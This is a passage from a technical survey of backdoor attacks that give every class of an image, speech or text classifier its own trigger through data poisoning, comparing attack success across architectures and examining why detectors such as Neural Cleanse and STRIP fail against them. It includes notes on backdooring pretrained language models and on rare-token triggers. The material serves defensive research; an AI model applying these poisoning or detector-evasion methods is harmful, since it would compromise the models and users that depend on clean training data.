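| FMBA | A classifier trained on clean data | The training set | Yes |
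| FSBA | A classifier similar to the victim | The training set | No |

The Universal Backdoor is at least as close to a black-box attack as FMBA, because the attacker needs less data and no more knowledge of the victim. The attacker does need false labels, but that is a separate constraint.

An attacker who can read the training set can also train a surrogate model on it, which takes computing time but gives the attacker no information about the victim's model. Yin and colleagues are right to exclude FSBA because it requires knowing the architecture, which the victim chooses later. Whether an attack needs a surrogate still matters when the attacker can add examples to a private collection but can't see the rest of it. If no public model covers similar classes, that attacker would have to use SFIBA or random patches.

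### IU on a vision transformer

The success of IU's triggers can depend heavily on the victim's choice of network. Lin and colleagues designed the triggers on a ResNet-18 and tested them on ImageNet-1K with three kinds of victim. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Poisoning rate | Altered images per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
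| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

The triggers worked at least as well on the larger ResNet as on the one they were designed for. On the transformer, the attack needed eight altered images per class to roughly match its success rate on a ResNet-18 with two. An attacker who can alter only two images per class and doesn't know the victim's architecture could therefore get a success rate of 79% or 5%, depending on which model the victim uses.

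Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two kinds of network represent images. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, whereas a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate. This explanation is plausible because IU adjusts every pixel of its noise to suit a ResNet.

But the transformer also classified ordinary images rather poorly, getting between 61.2% and 61.6% right, compared with about 69.7% for the much smaller ResNet-18. The only training recipe in the paper is standard for ResNets, and transformers usually need more data or heavier augmentation. If the transformer learned ordinary features badly, it may have learned the triggers badly too. Repeating the test with a recipe that suits transformers would show how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

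The Universal Backdoor may be less sensitive to the choice of victim model, because the surrogate is used only to choose which squares are black and which are white, and the squares aren't tuned to any network. But Schneider and colleagues tried only ResNets as victims, so we don't know how their attack would do against a transformer.

### FSBA and FMBA across architectures

Yin and colleagues tested many more combinations of surrogate and victim for their two clean-label attacks. The table shows a selection, including the worst results for FSBA. DenseNet-121 and VGG19 are convolutional networks.

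| Surrogate | Victim | Dataset | FSBA: ASR | FMBA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 74.1% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | ImageNet100 | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Animals90 | 85.7% | 100% |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | ImageNet100 | 74.1% | 99.3% |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | ImageNet100 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Vision transformer | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet100 | 62.1% | 99.3% |
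| Vision transformer | VGG19 | ImageNet100 | 99.5% | 99.6% |

FMBA's attack success rate never fell below 99.0%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its training on images from outside the target class, which FSBA doesn't use. FSBA's success rate was at least 99.1% across all five networks and three datasets when its surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

Yin and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that FSBA gets worse as the surrogate's and victim's architectures become less alike. Noise designed on a transformer did badly on three convolutional networks but almost perfectly on VGG19, which is no more like a transformer than the others are. Noise designed on a ResNet-18 worked on a transformer with ImageNet100 but much less well with CIFAR-10. FSBA's ASR was below 90% in only five of the 20 combinations of a surrogate with a different victim. An attacker who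 didn't know the victim's architecture would therefore often succeed with FSBA, but couldn't tell in advance whether it would work.

### Pretrained victims and unchanged recipes

With about five altered images per class, FMBA reached 99.2% on a transformer and IU reached 57.7%. FMBA's design should not get credit for the whole difference, because FMBA had to cover 100 classes and IU 1,000, and the two transformers almost certainly started from different weights.

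A victim can train a network from scratch or fine-tune one already trained on another dataset. Yin and colleagues describe their ResNet-18 and VGG19 victims as pretrained. They don't say so for the transformer, but its 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it was too, since transformers trained on only 50,000 small images normally score much lower. IU's transformer, at 61% accuracy, seems to have been trained from scratch.

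Pretraining could make a surrogate unusually informative about the victim. ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet-1K, which most public image networks were trained on. If the surrogate and the victim both started from such weights, both had already learned to recognise these 100 classes from largely the same photographs. The attacker would then estimate how the victim represents a class much more accurately than for a network that has yet to develop its features. The triggers would also more easily work as adversarial examples, which fool a model without a backdoor. Yin and colleagues tested whether they did so on a clean VGG19 and a clean DenseNet-121, but not on a transformer.

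Fine-tuning might also work against the attacker. It usually involves less training and smaller changes to the parameters, so a network could have too little time to learn a rare trigger. Schneider and colleagues trained all their victims from scratch and call for more research on fine-tuned ones. Yin and colleagues provide some of that evidence. In their reruns with ImageNet100, the Universal Backdoor reached 99.8% and 99.9% on two pretrained victims. But they gave each rival attack the access they believed it required, and they believed the Universal Backdoor required knowledge of the victim, so they may have used a surrogate that matched it. If so, the reruns show that the attack works on fine-tuned victims but not that it carries over to an unknown network.

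A victim also chooses the training recipe, which the experiments rarely vary. On ImageNet-1K, Schneider and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used almost the same one, with 90 epochs and a learning rate (the size of each training step) that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every 30 epochs. *SFIBA* provides the clearest test of a change in recipe. It trained every victim both with and without data augmentation, and the mean ASR never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. This result favors the attacker, but the experiments varied only one part of the recipe, tested an attack that uses no surrogate, and didn't include a transformer.

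A fair comparison would test FMBA and IU on the same dataset and the same transformer, once with the transformer trained from scratch and once with it fine-tuned. Until someone does this, FMBA's results are good evidence only that triggers carry over between pretrained networks on up to 100 classes.

### Several triggers in speech classifiers

Speech classifiers can also have many classes, as a voice-controlled device may have to recognise dozens of commands. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors at once in speech-command classifiers, using about 65,000 recordings of ten spoken words.

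The attack uses speakers' voices as triggers. Each new speaker can provide another trigger, whereas raising a recording's pitch allows only one backdoor because pitch can shift only within a limited range. To add a trigger, the attacker uses a public speech model to convert a recording into a sequence of vectors, each describing a moment of sound. A clustering method groups similar vectors, and the attacker replaces one group with the closest matches from recordings of the trigger speaker. A second model converts the result back into sound. The word stays the same, but part of it has the trigger speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable.

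The attacker in *Pmeta-TLA* also controls training, and uses this control in two ways. Meta-learning trains the classifier on several backdoors in a way that helps it learn further ones quickly. The other method, called PCGrad, deals with conflicts between the backdoors and ordinary accuracy. Let $g_M$ be the gradient for the clean examples, which determines how training would change the parameters to suit them, and $g_k$ the gradient for backdoor $k$. Let $u$ be $g_M$ scaled to length 1. If the two gradients conflict, so that $u \cdot g_k$ is negative, PCGrad replaces $g_k$ with a version that no longer has the conflicting part:

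$$g_k' = g_k - (u \cdot g_k)\,u$$

Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers in the ordinary way on the same kind of poisoned data, which is close to what an attacker who can change only the training data could do. The ranges in the table cover four networks. The numbers of altered recordings are apparently per trigger.

| Training method | Triggers | Altered recordings | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
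| Ordinary | 1 | 350–400 | 97.1–98.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 400–450 | 96.7–97.5% |
| With meta-learning | 5 | 300–350 | 97.1–98.9% |
| With PCGrad | 5 | 400–450 | 98.8–99.5% |
| With both | 5 | 300–350 | 98.9–99.7% |

Controlling the training process raised the ASR by only two or three points and reduced the number of recordings needed per trigger by 50 to 100. Under ordinary training, using five triggers instead of one hardly weakened the attack. Both results suggest that an attacker who controls only the data would do nearly as well, at least with a few hundred examples of each trigger.

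However, *Pmeta-TLA* isn't an every-class attack. It describes its attack as all-to-all, but it planted at most six backdoors among ten classes, each linking a single source word to a single target word. The attack is more precisely class-specific, a term that an early review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), uses when a trigger's effect depends on the original class. An every-class attack has to be what the review calls class-agnostic, meaning that the trigger's effect doesn't depend on the original class.

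This makes the network's task much easier. If one voice turns "yes" into "no" and another turns "left" into "right", the network doesn't have to tell the voices apart. It can detect that part of the recording has a foreign timbre and infer the target from the original word. The high success rates are therefore little evidence of whether the network responds to each voice specifically. Playing each voice over all ten words would be a much better test.

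### A clean-label attack on speech

In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also attacked speech classifiers without changing labels. Their method resembles the hidden-trigger attack of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash. The attacker hides a sound in recordings of a source class, computes the features of those recordings, and then alters recordings of the target class until they have matching features.

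The new element is how the attacker finds the alterations. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, changes the recording in small steps. Let $x$ be the altered recording, $x_0$ the original, $h$ the surrogate's features, $h^*$ the features to be matched, $f$ the surrogate's prediction and $y$ the correct label. The reward for each step is

$$r = -\lambda_1\,\|h(x) - h^*\|_2 \;-\; \lambda_2\,\|x - x_0\|_2 \;+\; \lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) = y]$$

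The first two terms favour matching features and small changes. The third rewards changes that the surrogate still classifies correctly. Without it, the attack success rate on one network fell from 88.1% to 74.8%.

Huang and colleagues say the agent has an advantage because it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. This hardly matters to an attacker who can change only the training data, because they can't query the victim model but have full access to any surrogate, including its gradients.

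At a poisoning rate of 0.8%, the attack success rate was 85.2% to 93.2% for recognising spoken words, 85.7% to 92.1% for identifying one of 50 speakers, and 72.2% to 85.6% for recognising emotions. Each attack had a single target. On a dataset of 35 spoken commands, the researchers tried five targets, each in a separate model, with success rates from 78.9% for "no" to 89.6% for "left". The experiments therefore test the all-to-one goal, or a narrower one, since the method as described adds the trigger only to recordings of the source class.

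*DRL-CLBA* also includes a small test of transfer. The ASR was between 88% and 91% when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, and between 77% and 84% when the victim was a ResNet-50 and the surrogate was a different network. The paper calls the first case white-box and the second black-box, based on whether the surrogate matches the victim. By that standard, FMBA and the Universal Backdoor with a CLIP surrogate would both count as black-box.

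The threat model allows the attacker to influence training, but the procedure does not interfere with the victim's training, so the transfer result is relevant to an attacker who has access only to the data. The drop is moderate, closer to FSBA's better results than to IU's failure on the transformer, but it covers only one target class.

### Text classifiers

A limited search of the literature found no attack that gives every class of a text classifier its own trigger by poisoning only the training data.

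The nearest result is in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), where the attacker tampers with a pretrained language model that others will later fine-tune. Each trigger makes the model produce a fixed internal representation. When a victim fine-tunes the model to classify texts, each representation ends up in some class, but the attacker can't choose which. The paper therefore measures target label coverage, the share of classes that at least one trigger reaches. On a dataset of YouTube texts, coverage was 58% with one way of choosing the representations and 82% with another. Coverage was lower on datasets with more classes. This attacker controls far more than the training data and still doesn't reach every class, but this is partly because the attacker plants the triggers before knowing what the classes will be. Someone who poisons a labelled dataset doesn't have that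 problem.

Other attacks on text target only one class even when more are available. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (2024) tests its attack on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, but targets only the world news class.

Many studies use datasets with just two classes, which show little about covering every class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, used two datasets of film reviews and one of hate speech. They trained a surrogate, normally the language model BERT, and added triggers to the texts for which it gave the correct class the lowest probability. This usually worked better than choosing texts at random. The choices carried over to victim models with other architectures, especially when the surrogate and the victim were both transformers. This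 supports using surrogates for text, but Kirci and Gursoy used theirs only to choose which texts to alter, not to design triggers.

An every-class attack may be easier in text. One of the methods that Kirci and Gursoy tested inserts meaningless strings such as "cf", "tq" and "mn", all for the same target class. An attacker could instead assign each string to a different class, and such strings are plentiful, easy to tell apart and rare in ordinary writing. It is not yet known whether a classifier with hundreds of classes would learn them from a few examples each.

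## Whether every class is really covered, or only the average

Mean ASR is a good measure for an attacker who will need one class picked at random, but an every-class attack has the stricter goal of making any input able to reach any class. A mean of 95% over 1,000 classes is possible even if 50 triggers never work, which would leave the attacker unable to target those 50 classes.

### How much a mean guarantees

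A high mean does limit how badly the weakest class can do. Let $m$ be the mean over $K$ classes. The amounts by which the classes fall short of 100% add up to $K(1-m)$, and no single class can fall short by more than this total, so

$$\min_y \text{ASR}_y \;\ge\; 1 - K(1-m)$$

With ten classes and a mean success rate of 99%, the attack must succeed at least 90% of the time on the weakest class. With 1,000 classes and the same mean, it could fail completely on ten of them. The table applies this bound to published means for ResNet-family victim models.

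| Attack | Classes | Mean ASR | Classes that could be at zero | Lowest possible ASR for the weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFIBA, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.72% | 0 | 97% |
| SFIBA, GTSRB | 43 | 99.75% | 0 | 89% |
| SFIBA, ImageNet100 | 100 | 99.24% | 0 | 24% |
| FSBA, ImageNet100 | 100 | 99.96% | 0 | 96% |
| FMBA, ImageNet100 | 100 | 99.38% | 0 | 38% |
| Universal Backdoor, 8 images per class | 1,000 | 95.7% | 43 | 0% |
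| IU, 8 images per class | 1,000 | 93.8% | 62 | 0% |
| IU, 2 images per class | 1,000 | 72.0% | 280 | 0% |
| Random patches, 6 images per class | 2,000 | 99.98% | 0 | about 60% |

These are worst cases, not predictions, but they show that small differences between high means can matter. On ImageNet100, FSBA's mean nearly rules out a low success rate for any class, whereas SFIBA's mean is low enough that the attack could succeed only 24% of the time for one class. FSBA's mean fell to 62.1% when Yin and colleagues designed its triggers on a vision transformer and attacked a DenseNet-121. At that mean, the attack could fail completely for 37 classes. Among the table's attacks on 1,000 or more classes, only the random patches have a mean high enough to rule out complete failure for any class.

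### Ten classes of CIFAR-10

In *SFIBA*, Yin and colleagues list the ASR for each CIFAR-10 class on two networks. The lowest is 99.0%, for the third class on the ResNet-type network and the eighth class on VGG19. All the figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test images per class, so 99.0% would mean five failures. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In *FFCBA*, Yin and colleagues report attack success rates that are just as even across classes. The lowest rate for any class was 99.1% with FSBA and 99.5% with FMBA. The same class was weakest under both attacks (ships, if the classes are numbered in the usual order), but the gap is too small to matter to an attacker.

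Both papers therefore establish full coverage of ten classes. Per-class figures add least here, since SFIBA's mean alone implies an ASR of at least 97% for every class. Yin and colleagues omit per-class results for Animals90 and ImageNet100 because there are so many classes, but they could have reported the weakest class's ASR in one extra column.

### IU's thousand classes

Lin and colleagues sort the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into bands by ASR. The table merges some of the narrower ones.

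| ASR | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | 643 |
| 90–95% | 171 |
| 80–90% | 70 |
| 70–80% | 32 |
| 60–70% | 15 |
| 50–60% | 24 |
| Below 50% | 45 |

The paper doesn't state the poisoning rate for this run, but the bands narrow it down. The mean would be 86.8% if every class were at the bottom of its band and 93.9% if every class were at the top. IU's main results have a mean of 85.8% with five altered images per class and 94.4% with eleven, both outside that range, so this run probably used eight.

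Most classes did better than the mean, and nearly two-thirds had an ASR of at least 95%. But about one class in ten was below 75%, and one in twenty was below 55%. The 45 weakest classes, 4.5% of the total, account for between a fifth and a half of the total shortfall from 100% ASR.

Lin and colleagues don't name these 45 classes, and the lowest band includes both an ASR of 49% and one of zero. IU therefore did not cover every class in this run, although its mean ASR was probably above 90%.

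### Classes with the same code

One possible cause of such failures is that two classes have the same or nearly the same code. Schneider and colleagues say the Universal Backdoor's ASR on ImageNet-1K falls a few percentage points short of 100% because of the 30-bit length of their codes.

The Universal Backdoor bases each class's 30-bit code on the class's features, so similar classes may get the same code. The code records only which side of the centre a class lies on for each feature, not how far from the centre it is, and two breeds of terrier will probably lie on the same side for most features. If the codes were random, thirty bits would be plenty. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would have a one in $2^{30}$ (about a billion) chance of getting the same code, so the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 2,000.

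Two classes with the same code share a trigger, so at least one of them has an ASR of 50% or less. Classes whose codes differ in one bit have different triggers, but 29 of the 30 squares are identical, so only one square distinguishes them. With two altered images per class, the network may not learn to give that square enough weight. The differing bit is also likely to be unreliable. If two similar classes fall on opposite sides of the centre, both averages are probably close to it, so the corresponding feature does little to separate the classes in ordinary photographs.

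Longer codes helped IU, but the Universal Backdoor's success with 2,000 classes showed that code length isn't the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues explain that when LDA keeps too few dimensions, images from different classes end up in the same place.

IU can't separate two classes with identical codes either. These classes have the same neighbours in the graph, with the same weights, so the graph network would compute the same noise pattern for both. This may account for some of the 45 weakest classes. Lin and colleagues could check this without training another model by looking up whether each of these weak classes shares its code with a class where the attack succeeded.

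### Some target classes are harder than others

Some classes can also be harder to attack than others when there is only one trigger. In an appendix to their clean-label study, Wu and colleagues attacked nine CIFAR-100 classes one at a time. Each attack added the same small black and white patch to 100 images, a fifth of the target class, and left the labels correct. They chose the images in two ways. The first took the images that a clean network forgot most often, and the second also considered which wrong classes the network had confused them with. The class names follow the dataset's standard numbering.

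| Target class | Most forgotten images | Also considering the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 59.4% | 80.5% |
| Bowl | 85.4% | 91.7% |
| Chair | 59.4% | 73.5% |
| Dolphin | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| Lamp | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Mouse | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Plain | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| Rose | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Squirrel | 88.5% | 89.1% |

With the second method, the attack success rate ranged from 46.6% to 96.3% across classes. The easiest and hardest classes were the same under both methods, even though the attacks used different selections of images, so the differences between classes are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

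The reason may be that photographs of plains are simple and look much alike, while photographs of lamps vary much more. A network that recognises plains easily can classify them without relying on the trigger, which is the usual difficulty when the altered images are correctly labelled. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not apply in the same way to a dirty-label attack, where the altered images come from other classes.

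In their other experiments on CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues always used apples as the target. Apples happened to be representative, scoring 80.5% against a mean of 80.3% across the nine classes. If they had always used plains, the same attack would have looked far weaker.

An attacker who targets every class could compensate by altering more images in the harder classes, but the every-class attacks in the table of means all divide their altered images equally among the classes.

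### When the trigger makes the difference

Differences between target classes can also come from their triggers. When Yin and colleagues removed the wavelet step from SFIBA, its attack success rate ranged from 21.2% to 48.2% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each class had its own block and colour channel, so the classes with lower rates may have had less effective blocks or channels.

The pattern of results supports this. According to the paper, SFIBA fills the blocks in the blue channel first, then red, then green. CIFAR-10 images have four blocks per channel, so the first four classes should have had blue triggers, the next four red and the last two green. The mean ASR was 26.5% for the first group, 43.5% for the second and 36.8% for the third.

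Wu and colleagues found the same order with a different trigger, which reduces the number of shades in one colour channel. When they altered a quarter of one CIFAR-10 class, the attack success rate was 84.1% for red, 72.2% for green and 68.6% for blue. They suggest that features in the red and green channels are more useful to networks. People are least sensitive to blue, so a trigger is hardest to see in that channel, but networks also seem to learn it least easily there.

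This reading of SFIBA's results is tentative because there are only ten classes and the paper's formula for assigning them to channels contains an error. Swapping the triggers between classes and retraining would show how much of the difference depends on the trigger.

### Choosing which class maps to which

An image's original class may also matter. Wang and colleagues studied this in all-to-X attacks, which use a single trigger and let the original class determine the target. The attacker divides the classes into $X$ groups and assigns one target to each group. With the usual mappings, either random or to the next class in the list, more targets made the attack harder. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 87.8% with one target to 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

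Wang and colleagues' method uses a surrogate model to compute the average features of each class. It groups similar classes, so that the network can recognise each group more easily, and then gives the groups targets that are as far away as possible in the surrogate's features. If $C_i$ is a group, $G(C_i)$ its target and $d_{j,k}$ the distance between classes $j$ and $k$, the assignment maximises

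$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in C_i} d_{j,\,G(C_i)}$$

With ten groups on CIFAR-10, the method mostly pairs animals with vehicles. It maps cats to ships, ships to cats, dogs to aeroplanes and deer to cars. There are six animal classes but only four vehicle classes, so it maps frogs and horses to each other.

The table gives the average gain in ASR over the usual mappings, apparently in percentage points, with the number of targets in brackets.

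| Dataset | Fewest targets | Half of the classes | Every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (2) | 9.2 (5) | 5.8 (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (10) | 17.5 (50) | 5.7 (100) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 (20) | 14.0 (100) | 6.4 (200) |

On the two larger datasets, the gain is smallest when every class is a target. Each group then contains one class, so only the choice of targets can help. In an experiment with 20 targets on CIFAR-100, grouping alone came within a point of the full method, while choosing distant targets for random groups fell 24 points short.

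The evidence that distance itself affects ASR is modest. Across all-to-all mappings on CIFAR-10, distance and ASR had a correlation of 0.416, which Wang and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. If the correlation is real, distance accounts for about 17% of the variation in ASR.

An every-class attack can't avoid the difficult pairs of original and target classes, because it must be able to get a cat classified as either a dog or a ship. There are 90 such pairs with ten classes and 999,000 with 1,000. The ASR for one target class is an average over the classes that the images come from. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show that the same pairs would be difficult, since their network has to recognise the original class to choose the target, which a class-specific trigger doesn't require. For SFIBA on CIFAR-10, the averaging hardly matters. If the 500 test images came equally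 from all ten classes, even five failures from the same class would leave that pair at 90%.

### Averages in targeted poisoning

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much an average can hide. They study targeted poisoning, a related attack that uses no trigger. The attacker alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image, which the attacker can't change.

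Xu and colleagues took 100 test images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They made eight attempts at each of these 900 attacks, altering 1% of the training data. The mean attack success rate was 78.9%, but few of the attacks were close to it. Of the 900, 58.7% succeeded every time, while 17.4% succeeded in at most three of the eight attempts.

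They could predict many of the difficult cases from clean training. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all epochs. Images that the networks consistently got right were harder to attack. For some target classes, the mean attack success rate on such images was as low as 47.3%, compared with 93.8% for images they often got wrong. The measure resembles the forgetting counts that Wu and colleagues used to choose training images.

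Xu and colleagues' evidence is about averages and doesn't cover backdoors, which they explicitly leave out because they expect the difficulty to depend mainly on the trigger. The attacks they study target single test images, and the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training method. Their recommendation to evaluate attacks on the hardest cases still applies to every-class attacks, because reaching every class requires reaching the hardest one.

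### Minimums, percentiles and repeated runs

A report on an every-class attack should give the ASR of the weakest class. With many classes, it should also give low percentiles, such as the 5th and 10th, because the minimum is sensitive to chance. If 1,000 triggers all had a true ASR of 95% and researchers tested each on 50 images, the weakest would probably score only 82% or 84%. Testing each trigger on thousands of images would largely remove this problem, and it takes little compute once the model is trained.

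Both figures should come from several independently trained victim models. Wang and colleagues trained five models for each setting and report standard deviations, but not the ASR for individual classes. In their tests with five targets on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, and from 0.5 to 1.3 points at 1%. Results therefore seem to vary more when few images are altered, as is usual in an every-class attack. The ASR of a single class would probably vary more than these means.

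*SFIBA* and *FFCBA* meet the first requirement on CIFAR-10 but not on their larger datasets, and neither reports the spread over repeated runs. Doan and colleagues' results for individual digits meet it for Marksman on MNIST. Lin and colleagues' bands are enough to estimate the percentiles on ImageNet-1K, but not the minimum. The Universal Backdoor's mean of 95.7% doesn't show whether any of the 1,000 classes failed.

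IU also shows why a single run is not enough. Lin and colleagues report means of 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% in three experiments with eight altered images per class and apparently identical settings. The gap between the highest and lowest is equivalent to 25 classes going from complete success to complete failure. Training several more victims on the same poisoned data would show whether the same 45 classes fail each time. If so, an attacker could identify them in advance with a test model and give them more altered images. If different classes fail each time, the attacker can't know which triggers will work on the victim's model.

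## What defenders can detect when every class is a target

Many defences examine a model class by class, looking for one that behaves differently from the rest. That makes sense if the attacker has chosen a single target, but when every class is a target, the defender has no clean classes left for comparison.

### The search for one unusual class

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector from 2019, looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign any image to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. A clean class usually needs a large pattern, which has to overpower whatever the image shows. For a backdoored class, something like the trigger is enough. Let $s_i$ be the size of the pattern for class $i$ and $m$ the median size. The class gets the score

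$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - m|}$$

and a small pattern with a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. The denominator measures how much the sizes normally vary. The pattern sizes in this example are invented.

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern size if only A is a target | 20 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
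| Score | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Pattern size if every class is a target | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Score | 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Class A needs a pattern of size 20 in both models. In the first model the median is 100, so class A stands out. In the second the median is also 20, and no class scores above 1.3, although all seven have a backdoor. The rule can work when there are only a few targets, because the clean classes still determine the median, but it fails once most classes are targets.

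Yin and colleagues report in *FFCBA* that Neural Cleanse's scores stayed below 2 for both of their attacks. They also tested EBBA, which calculates an energy for each class from the model's outputs and looks for an abnormally high one. The energies were nearly uniform on ImageNet100, and Yin and colleagues say EBBA is bound to fail when every class is a target. Lin and colleagues tested IU against MM-BD, which also looks for a class that stands out. The p-values at the three poisoning rates were 0.075, 0.120 and 0.129, all above the 0.05 threshold below which MM-BD reports a backdoor.

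Neural Cleanse failed with far fewer targets in the tests of Wang and colleagues, where two targets among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were enough to hide the outlier. Their attacks use one trigger whose effect depends on the original class, so probably no small pattern sends every image to the same class. If an every-class attack instead uses a fixed trigger for each class, a small pattern should exist for every class, and all of these patterns would look suspiciously small next to those of a clean model.

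A defender could therefore compare a suspect model with clean ones, as BARBIE, a detector from 2025, does. It counted two, three and then four violations of its criteria as IU's poisoning rate rose, but Lin and colleagues, who had only a few clean models to work with, set the limit at five. The rising count is suggestive, but its meaning depends on how many violations clean models of the same kind produce.

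Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, also avoid comparing classes with each other. Their detector searches for an artificial input $z$ that the model confidently assigns to some class, although the input's internal features resemble those of no known class. It minimises

$$C(z) + \beta\,H(z)$$

where $C$ measures the resemblance to the typical features of all known classes, $H$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If a confident solution has a $C$ below a fixed threshold, the detector reports an attack. It needs 30 clean images per class and no access to the training data.

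Yang and colleagues designed the method for a different, trigger-free attack, which gives images of an unknown class the label of a known one. Each model they attacked had at most ten classes, only one of which was a target. The method might also react to a thousand unusual patches, but it would probably have more trouble with triggers that imitate their target classes, as FFCBA's do.

### Detectors that examine one input at a time

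Some detectors test only whether the model responds to a particular image as if it contained a trigger. STRIP blends the image with other pictures, SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, and IBD-PSC amplifies some of the model's parameters. If the prediction stays the same, the image is suspicious. These methods assume that a network reacts so strongly to a trigger that other changes hardly affect its prediction. That assumption could hold even if the network has learned a thousand triggers.

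Lin and colleagues tested all three on IU and reported the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | 0.16% poisoned | 0.39% poisoned | 0.62% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

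IBD-PSC detected some signal at the two higher rates. At the lowest rate, its area of 0.27 was far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, although Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable there. The triggered images looked systematically less suspicious than the clean ones, and reversing the ranking would have given 0.73. But a defender can't know in advance that the ranking needs reversing.

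IBD-PSC's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images found, was only about 0.05 even where the area under the curve was 0.75. Either the threshold for raising an alarm was poorly suited to this attack or the test contained very few triggered images.

STRIP did much better against the Universal Backdoor. Schneider and colleagues measured an area of 0.879 for the patch version and 0.687 for the blended one. If the defender tolerates false alarms on 10% of clean images, STRIP misses 39% of the patches and 68% of the blended triggers. Triggers that are easier to see therefore also seem easier to detect automatically. Yin and colleagues report that neither STRIP nor IBD-PSC worked against FFCBA.

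Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that separate triggers are easier to defend against than a single trigger with many targets. They used IBD-PSC to pick out 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and then made the model unlearn those images. Their single-trigger attack kept an ASR of 72.5% with ten targets, whereas One-to-N, which has a separate trigger for each class, stayed below 40% with two, five, eight or ten targets. They explain that One-to-N is in effect several single-target attacks and keeps the weakness of each. But One-to-N is weak even without a defence. In *FFCBA*, its undefended ASR on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was only 42%, so IBD-PSC may explain little of its low ASR in Wang and colleagues' test.

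### Removing the backdoor after training

A defender can also try to repair a model without first confirming that it has a backdoor. Fine-tuning continues the training on trusted images. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on such images, then fine-tunes what remains. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

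Schneider et al. and Lin et al. tested all three on ImageNet-1K. The defender had 1% of the clean dataset, about 12,800 images, and could lose at most two percentage points of benign accuracy. The table gives the ASR after each defence, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Backdoor, patch | 0.16% | 70.3% (9.8) | 73.5% (6.6) | 73.9% (6.2) |
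| Universal Backdoor, patch | 0.39% | 94.5% (1.0) | 95.2% (0.3) | 94.6% (0.9) |
| Universal Backdoor, patch | 0.62% | 95.5% (0.2) | 95.6% (0.1) | 95.3% (0.4) |
| IU | 0.16% | 65.3% (7.7) | 65.2% (7.8) | 67.1% (4.9) |
| IU | 0.39% | 81.9% (3.9) | 82.2% (3.6) | 81.1% (4.7) |
| IU | 0.62% | 85.5% (5.8) | 87.7% (3.6) | 84.3% (7.0) |
| Random patches | 0.62% | 99.5% (0.5) | 99.9% (0.1) | 99.9% (0.1) |

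The defences noticeably weakened backdoors learned from two images per class. At higher rates they barely affected the patches but still lowered IU by 3.6 to 7 points. Neural Cleanse also has a removal step, which trains the model to ignore the pattern it found. This step lowered the Universal Backdoor's ASR by 10 points at the lowest rate, slightly more than any other defence, even though Neural Cleanse concentrates on one class.

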